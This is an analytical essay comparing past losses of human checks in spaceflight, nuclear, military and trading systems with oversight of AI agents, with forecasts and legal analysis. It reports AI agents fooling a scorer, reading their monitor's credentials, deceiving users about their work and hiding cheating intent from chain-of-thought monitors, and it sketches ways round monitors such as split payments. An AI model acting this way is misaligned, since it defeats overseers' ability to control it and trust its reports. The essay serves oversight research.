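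In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and hot gas eroded the main seal and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed data on the effect of cold, but gave the work low priority because they thought such weather was unlikely to return. In the month before Challenger's launch, NASA marked the problem as closed in its tracking system. Challenger took off on a cold morning, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

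When NASA found faults that plainly threatened a shuttle, such as damaged wiring, it halted launches, sometimes for months. The O-ring problems never looked that clearly dangerous, because shuttles came back from every flight with some anomaly and several good results often followed a bad one. The board wrote that "taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct."

NASA held a formal review before every launch, but senior managers did not correct the engineers. Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes this to "structural secrecy": nobody hid the erosion, but senior managers depended on the project's own analysis of how serious it was.

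Both parts of this account fit what happened at OpenAI over the summer. Earlier oddities had caused no obvious harm, and the leaders who approved the restart relied on a picture of events that left out the message board.

### Blame stops the search

An accident can reveal that a check has already stopped working, but this is missed if everyone agrees that the operator made a mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water. The operators misread the situation and switched off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed "human error", though a presidential commission later also described systemic problems at the plant.

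In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped most of the blame. Slow, expert investigation before the publicity seems to help keep blame off the operators. That may be one reason regulators fined Knight Capital and Citigroup themselves, in both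 cases more than a year after the event.

### Checks that nobody listed

The other causes explain why people overlook the failure of a check they know about. Incidental checks are easier to lose because nobody lists them. Knight's list of its own controls, for example, could hardly have included a trader's habit of stopping once an order was filled.

Bainbridge's account of automation helps explain the omission. Engineers divide a job into tasks, automate the ones they can, and leave the rest to the operator. A limit that exists because the work is slow is not a task, so they neither automate it nor assign it to anyone. The Israeli officer who complained of a "human bottleneck" was unusual in noticing such a limit before the work was automated.

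### The Patriot killings of 2003

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a case outside the eight that can test these explanations. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing Kevin Main and David Williams, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing Nathan White. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

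John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

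That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each shot. Crews reported several near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and the Army came away confident. It then cut the crews' training and average experience. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, which by his account had no effect.

In late March 2003 a Patriot unit shot down the Tornado after the system classified it as a missile aimed at the unit's radar. Afterwards, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before any launch.

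About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the interceptor hit White's F/A-18.

Automation bias explains these events best. Both crews believed the threat shown on their screens, as their training had taught them to. People had also come to accept odd events, clearly so with the near misses of 1991, and similar incidents had occurred in later tests. Lack of skill also mattered, though the crews had mostly never acquired the skills rather than lost them through disuse. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

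The blame fit the pattern Elish describes. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board had judged the officer with hindsight.

The evidence for fading attention is weaker. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". The two shootdowns look more like cases of such trust, since nobody missed a signal. No unlisted check disappeared either, because human approval was a named setting and people knew when they had switched it off.

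The operators' actions don't fully explain the Patriot incidents either. A British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot incidents as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley's account partly supports this, because the automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence a decision. He is also assessing events he says he predicted, though an Army investigator later told him that in his 1992 paper he had foreseen everything that went wrong.

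After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more in that war. This restored check worked partly because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. Asking for permission would often have taken too long to stop one. The law already required "positive human control", but nobody had defined it, and Hawley says that officials considered a "warm body" at the controls enough. The manufacturer's wording was no clearer. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer as offering a "man-in-the-loop" override, but in automatic mode the operator is on the loop at most.

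### Two handovers that did not fail

Most of the eight cases are well documented because something went wrong, and a feature that failures share proves little unless it is rarer among successes. For example, the limits that came from human labour disappeared in all eight cases, but they also disappeared when lifts lost their operators, and that left nobody less protected. The cases are also not fully independent, since Claude appears in those involving target lists, break-ins and coding agents.

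In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control that decision.

The best-known argument for this comes from the night of 26 September 1983, which the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he didn't fully trust the new system, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the alerts.

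Unlike the Patriot crews, Petrov had a reason from outside the machine to doubt it. But nobody had made such doubt part of the procedure. His job was to pass on what the system showed, and a more obedient officer might have done so.

Nuclear forces have also avoided the pressure that made human approval a formality elsewhere. Launch decisions almost never arise, so automating them saves no money, and there are never too many for people to handle. The case shows that governments can keep human approval in place for decades when they fear a mistake more than a delay, but it gives little reason to expect the same for decisions that an office makes a thousand times a day.

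Operators once drove lifts by hand, closed the doors, stopped level with the floor and turned people away when the car was full. Automatic lifts gradually replaced them, especially after a strike by lift operators and other building workers disrupted New York in 1945. Lifts did not become dangerous without operators, but doors and brakes improved over the same decades, so it is hard to isolate the effect of removing operators.

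Engineers could list nearly everything a lift operator did for safety and build a device for each task. An interlock keeps the car from moving with its doors open, and a sensor detects too much weight. If a device fails, the lift stops, which is annoying but usually safe. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Only the operator's incidental work, such as noticing a stranger, had no replacement.

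Stopping is much harder in the air, yet automation has helped there too. Elish notes that flying has become significantly safer as aircraft have become highly automated. The Navy pilots Kahn describes, who keep their hands off the controls during takeoff, are another example of people who do more good out of the loop. But automation has also left some crews less prepared for emergencies. Elish describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

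Removing a person is not in itself evidence of danger. It is more worrying if nobody can list what the person did, or if the machine has no safe way to stop.

### Human judgment was often poor

A defender of automation can object that the old human checks were never very good. Specialists on the exchange floor cheated their customers. People chose the car in Kabul as a target and left a school on a list of military targets. Three weeks before Petrov's decision, a Soviet pilot followed an airliner that had strayed off course and shot it down on orders from the ground, killing 269 people. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was diving towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

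The objection is right about individual decisions. Comparing a machine with an ideal reviewer makes the machine look worse than it is, and evidence from coding agents suggests that real reviewers are often easy to outperform. But a bad human decision doesn't always show that the person was the weak part of the system. *Machine Failing* includes the Vincennes among its examples of flawed software development, and at Three Mile Island the design of the control room misled the operators.

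But a lower error rate does not guarantee less damage, because firms that use the same software can all fail at once. If a clerk at each of a hundred firms makes a serious mistake on one day in twenty, five firms have a problem on an average day and about a dozen on the worst day of the year. If the firms then all install the same software, which goes wrong on one day in fifty, the average falls to two firms a day, but all hundred fail on the same day. Over fifty days, the clerks cause about 250 separate failures and the software causes one joint failure. The software is an improvement unless the joint failure does more than 250 times as much damage as a single one. It probably doesn't for payments, but it might for a stock market in which everyone sells at the same moment.

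People's slowness also limited how much damage a bad decision could do, as the target lists in Gaza illustrate. Supporters of automation can therefore underestimate what that slowness prevented, even if they are right that people judge badly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading, drone warfare and cyber operations differ from each other, and from AI agents, in ways that affect whether losing a human check leads to harm and whether anyone restores the check.

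| | Stock trading | Air strikes and drones | Cyber attacks | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the action? | Often, at a cost | No | Rarely | File edits usually, messages and payments often not |
| How much can outsiders see? | A good deal | Very little | Fragments | What companies publish |
| Does a regulator have the data? | Yes | No | No | Only in part |
| Does a rival gain from delay? | Yes | Yes, in combat | Yes | Yes, but usually over weeks |
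| Can the system work against its own supervisors' checks? | No | No | No | Yes |

Which check matters most depends on whether an action can be reversed. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of 6 May 2010 the same evening, so later review partly replaced prior approval. Review after a missile strike can only help protect people from future mistakes. Coding agents take both reversible and irreversible actions within minutes of each other, such as editing a file that can be restored and then sending an email that can't be recalled. An agent's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm it may do.

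Secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Traders, economists and rival firms all used the same records when they argued about the 2010 crash, whereas outsiders still cannot tell how much AI contributed to the strike on Minab. AI companies fall between these two cases, because they have published unusually frank accounts of their failures but choose what to publish.

Even an official overseer needs independent data. Vaughan found that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the programmes they oversaw for money and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was independent, but it visited rarely and heard only about problems engineers already considered serious. NASA changed its safety structure after Challenger, but not in the way the investigating commission had wanted, and budget cuts helped to undo other improvements. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam damaged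 its wing. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and NASA had accepted the strikes much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. METR's investigators at OpenAI had more access than NASA's outside panel, but they too relied on records supplied by the organisation they were examining.

Rivals make slow checks risky. A drone pilot who waits may lose the target, and a trading firm that waits loses the trade. Programmers rarely face an opponent who acts within seconds, so they should find it easier to keep a pause before an irreversible step. But NASA's history is a reason not to rely on this. The agency had no enemy waiting to exploit a late launch, yet schedules and budgets alone created enough pressure to weaken its checks, as they did at the software company that told its developers to double their output.

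The last difference is the most serious for the comparison with AI agents. None of these systems tried to escape the control of the people who built or ran it. Knight's router had no information about its $2 million limit, and it would not have tried to get round one that worked. A guided drone does not jam its own pilot's signal. Stuxnet hid its sabotage from the engineers at Natanz because its makers had built it to do so, and it did not deceive those makers. In all of these cases, a check failed because people had designed it badly, neglected it or switched it off.

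OpenAI's agents, by contrast, tried to fool a scorer they believed existed and read the credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a check as another obstacle, even without malice or anything like a human motive.

A check's good record is weaker evidence of safety when an agent can look for ways around it. Suppose a company has two checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss the same action only 1% of the time. But if an agent has found a way past one check that also works on the other, the combined figure can be as high as 10%. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped the same oversized order however often a trader sent it. An agent that meets a block may keep trying other actions until it finds one the block does not cover.

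Experience from the older fields also supports setting fixed limits, rehearsing shutdowns and planting errors to test reviewers. People developed these methods for systems that behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking. An agent might recognise a planted test, or obtain the authority to change a limit. The histories are therefore a better guide to how people lose a check than to how well a restored check will constrain an agent.

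## Where oversight of general AI agents is likely to weaken next

Most people who could use an AI agent are not programmers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Meta launched agents that handle email, shopping and office work. The eight cases suggest which checks on such agents will weaken, but any forecast is less certain when an agent looks for ways around a check.

The probabilities given for the forecasts below are rough judgments based on the cases and current trends. Even if they are accurate, about three in ten forecasts given a 70% probability will be wrong.

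### Approving emails and purchases

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* says that Operator, an agent released in January 2025, was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. But according to AARP, it spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist who had not approved the purchase.

OpenAI's current agents, called Dots, run all the time and work through the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users set a Dot's goals and define what it can do alone, and that a separate check runs before it acts. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, needs a new approval for every purchase, even from a shop the user has already connected. Muse also needs separate permissions to read email and to send it.

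A standing permission can cover more than the user expects. Matt Robb was selling a keyboard in Toronto and had let Meta's Muse answer messages from buyers on Facebook Marketplace. In late September, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard and suggested that Robb was at home. He was away, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before a visit.

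Coding agents are the closest precedent. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approvals, either entirely or for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. Someone who uses an agent to answer forty emails a day has the same reason to stop reading approval prompts, because there are so many of them.

By the end of 2027, Dots and Muse will probably both send routine messages by default without asking about each one, once a user has let them send messages at all. The probability is about 80%, because Claude Code went from offering automatic approval as a preview to making it the default in under five months. The main doubt is that a sent email can't be taken back, so a few embarrassing public mistakes could persuade a company to keep asking for approval.

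Approval of purchases should last longer. There is about a 55% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least one of the two agents will buy things below a spending limit without a separate approval. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), so it would lose revenue whenever a shopper gives up at the approval step. But Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

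### Reviewing finished work

When agents produce more work than people can read, people review a smaller share of it or spend less time on each piece. The software company that doubled its developers' output reviewed a smaller share of the work, while the Israeli officers reportedly spent only 20 seconds on a target.

OpenAI's researchers may soon have the same difficulty. In October 2026, their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time doesn't measure useful output. But if a person needs an hour to review one agent workday, the increase would have raised each researcher's daily review time from about half an hour to 5.7 hours, most of a workday. Another elevenfold increase would raise it to about 63 hours.

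One response is to check evidence about the work instead of the work itself. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how programmers are moving from verifying the work themselves to relying on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. This saves a lot of time, but the reliability of the evidence depends on the agent's honesty. In September OpenAI abandoned its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

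Careful review also keeps finding mistakes. On 6 October OpenAI published manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Few companies examine an internal spreadsheet or a routine code change that closely.

By the end of 2027, people will probably (about a 70% chance) review fewer than half of the code changes at companies where agents write most of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68% in roughly a year, and at that pace it would drop below half in early 2027. But that company had set an unusual target for output, and the share has been much steadier in open-source projects. Published studies showing that people still review most changes at several such companies would refute the forecast.

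### Interrupting several agents at once

The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that one person will be able to control several Dots, so consumers may soon run several agents too.

A person who divides an hour equally among four agents leaves each one unwatched for 45 minutes. Muse lets users watch its browser, take over or stop the task, but these controls work only while someone is watching. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop a single order router even though they were watching.

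Users may also stop an agent too late. The French company Mistral warns users of its agent, Work, that the stop button is not guaranteed to prevent an action. If an action has already reached another system, Mistral's *Safety and approvals* advises them to "consider it as done".

In February 2026 Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns. If Anthropic repeats the measurement before the end of 2027, there is about a 70% chance that the figure will be below 5%, because people are running more agents in parallel and the agents need fewer corrections.

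A lower figure could be good news if it only means agents make fewer mistakes. To find out, researchers could plant a harmful action in one session and compare people watching one agent with people watching four. If both groups stop it equally often and equally fast, running many agents has not weakened this check.

### Reading the alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and its monitoring software wrongly flags 0.4% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked ordinary actions in an early test. That makes 4,000 false alarms a day. Reading them at five minutes each would take 42 people working full time, so the company will use software to decide which alarms a person sees.

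Citigroup's risk team already had such a filter in 2022, and it hid nearly all the alerts about suspended orders during the mistaken sale. That filter followed simple rules, but companies that run AI agents now often have another AI model do the filtering. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes using one advanced agent to monitor another as typical.

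OpenAI's Auto-review, one of these monitors, refused about 90% of test cases in which a coding agent went too far, and 99% of those in which someone had hijacked the agent to run code or steal data. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

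By the end of 2028, at least one company or public body will probably (about 65%) publish an account of a serious incident in which software raised a correct alarm and other software kept it from reaching a person in time. A crude filter has already done this at a bank, and AI developers have published detailed accounts of their failures, but they may not disclose the next one. If no incident report published by then describes such a case, the forecast is wrong, though the lack of a report would be weak evidence that no such incident happened.

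### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that Dots find ways to help "before you ask". For example, a Dot may detect that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check whether the shop matches prices, and start a refund request once the user approves.

The user still approves the refund, but the Dot selected the television for her to review. If it brings her five matters every morning, she may never think about a sixth. Target lists for air strikes had the same effect on a larger scale, because officers could reject a name but the software determined which names they considered.

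Until recently, the cost of computing limited how much an agent could do unasked. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers because Dots needed so much computing power. Efficiency improvements then let OpenAI include them in the cheaper Plus plan from 2 December at no extra charge. On the same day, OpenAI announced that Dots were on by default for Enterprise customers.

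OpenAI's accounts of its own research suggest that people still make much of this choice. The September account, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. In interviews for the November account, staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

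There is about a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, a company with a widely used agent will report that the agent started most of its completed tasks without a request or schedule from the user. Companies have begun selling agents that can do this, but in most of the eight cases people kept the choice of goal longer than their other roles, and users may find uninvited help annoying. Usage figures from OpenAI and Meta would refute the forecast if they showed that users' requests still started most tasks.

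### Supervising AI research inside the laboratories

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the research tasks its staff give them without anyone stepping in. In November it published these estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

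When a person has to step in, they also get a chance to notice something wrong. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks still involved at least one intervention. Conversations between colleagues can also serve as a check, because someone helping to fix an experiment can ask why it is being run. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding them.

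Outsiders see little of this. When METR assessed in November whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. Military secrecy similarly limits what outsiders can learn about air strikes. AISI wrote in October that progress had outpaced several practices used to oversee advanced AI, and that risks were now arising during development. But in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to help develop standards and does not seek to impose requirements.

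Companies can still stop their own research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Further restrictions in August cut the computing power for its Astra models by 59% in a week, but its researchers used more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the cut.

There is about a 75% chance that, by the end of 2027, OpenAI's agents will complete more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks unaided while no outside body has regular access to unredacted records of that work. If the share completed unaided kept rising as it did between March and October, it would pass half in about five months. Companies have little reason to open their records unless a law or another serious incident forces them to.

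### Written reasoning as a check

Many AI models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer, and people can read it to check the model. Trading, drone warfare and cyber operations had no similar check. Knight Capital's router did not record why it sent an order, and supervisors cannot read the thoughts of the clerks they oversee.

Suppose an office agent has to pay an $18,000 bill, and any payment above $10,000 needs a second signature. The agent might write, "Two payments of $9,000 will avoid the signature." A monitor that sees only the payments might not flag them, but one that reads this sentence can stop them.

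Developers first got models to reason in words because it helped the models solve harder problems. The reasoning also let people monitor the models, but this check was incidental, so developers could lose it while trying to improve something else. This time, researchers noticed the check early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

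The check can fail if the model does the work without writing down the important part, or writes something innocent that does not match what it does. If training penalises the sentence about avoiding the signature, the agent may stop making such payments, or it may learn to make them without writing the sentence.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues, mostly researchers at OpenAI, penalised a model during training for writing that it meant to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat.

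Other results were more encouraging. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that ordinary reinforcement learning, at the scale of the time, did not make models much harder to monitor. Newer models seem to be harder to monitor. AISI has tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor in its pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also warned that this kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*.

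The older histories offer no basis for estimating how long the check will last. Developers can slow its decline by not training models on how their reasoning looks. They also need monitors that evaluate actions without relying on the reasoning. In the example, such a monitor would flag two payments to the same supplier on the same day that add up to one bill.

### Where checks should hold

Oversight has the best prospects in payments, because somebody has to bear the loss. When Muse shops through Link, Stripe's payment service, it can use a virtual card that works only for the purchase the user approved. Visa applies its usual dispute rules to purchases by agents, and users have to set spending limits, according to the software vendor Beeble. OpenAI has trained its ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers, AARP reports.

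These limits resemble the hard blocks that stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order, and they work even if the user has stopped reading prompts. They don't prevent every mistake. An agent with a card limited to £60 can still buy shoes in the wrong size, but the user can return them.

Human approval generally matters less for actions that can be undone. If an agent edits a document badly, a user who notices later can restore the earlier version, so late review still protects her. This works only if the software keeps old versions and somebody eventually checks the edits. A company could reasonably let its agents edit documents freely but require human approval to delete the backups.

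Checks should also hold better where a regulator can demand records. Brokers kept their order limits partly because regulators such as the SEC and FCA could inspect those limits and fine firms that neglected them. A bank that uses an agent to trade still has to keep them, but a small business that lets an agent answer its customers usually faces no such inspection.

Public embarrassment can sometimes lead an organization to tighten oversight without a regulator forcing it to. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A company with impatient customers may be less willing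 to stop than AISI, a public body whose purpose is safety.

### Legal duties of human oversight

The most ambitious legal duty is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

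Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it does not cover most of what Dots and Muse do. It does not apply to an agent that reschedules a meeting, but it may apply to one that a company uses to rank job applicants.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Consumer agents will therefore have been on sale for more than a year before the first of these duties applies.

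The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets its users shift responsibility to the person overseeing it. For example, a city could answer critics of an unreliable benefits algorithm by pointing out that a caseworker reviews each decision, even if she agrees with nearly all of them.

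Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and the Citigroup trader confirmed the mistaken order. Both cases support Green's view. The requirement to be aware of automation bias looks particularly weak, since training doesn't prevent it. The bias also affects teams, so a second person may add less protection than the EU expects.

But repealing the duties would not improve the caseworker's review, and a legal duty at least gives her grounds to demand more time. The power to stop a system is also useful where somebody is watching and stopping is safe. Green proposes a stricter requirement, that before using an algorithm an agency show that it is appropriate and that people can actually oversee it as proposed. The public could review that evidence.

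A rule for AI agents could require companies to test their reviewers with planted errors and report how many dangerous actions the reviewers refuse at their normal workload, instead of only naming them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could have trained reviewers, a written procedure and a stop button without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything.

### Rival expectations

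The forecasts above describe checks that weaken separately, and the eight cases suggest that people restore some checks after a public failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a more serious possibility. It argues that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could lose influence over institutions even if no AI rebels and no one chooses that outcome.

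In all eight cases, limits that human labour had imposed disappeared, which fits this argument. It also fits that exchanges, brokers and OpenAI restored checks only after sudden and expensive failures, because a slow loss of influence might never produce such a failure. But the cases do not show people permanently losing control of an institution. Regulators changed the rules of the stock market after 2010 even though computers did most of the trading.

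Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations take a long time to adapt to a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that this limits how fast AI can change society. They also expect people to keep control of AI systems and develop new ways of supervising them. Anthropic reported in February that users gave Claude Code less freedom than it could handle, which lends some support to this view.

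Their view probably fits hospitals and banks better than consumer software. A hospital may need years to change a procedure, but OpenAI switched Dots on by default for Enterprise customers about two months after launching them for Pro subscribers. If, at the end of 2027, people still approve most of their agents' emails and review most code, slow institutions will be a likely explanation.

Anthropic expects approvals to decline but regards this as less of a loss. It argues that people need to be able to see what an agent is doing and intervene, and it wants policymakers to secure that ability instead of prescribing approvals. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026) summarises this as a preference for enabling intervention over rigid controls. The experiment with 1,053 testers gives Anthropic a good argument against routine approvals but less support for relying on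 interruption, because it didn't test how quickly people notice a harmful action already under way.

The argument is strongest for work that takes hours and that people can undo. A researcher who finds at noon that an agent has misunderstood her experiment can stop it and lose only a morning. The argument is weakest for a payment, deletion or message that takes effect within a second. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. They are more likely to read requests for review if they get three a day instead of three hundred.
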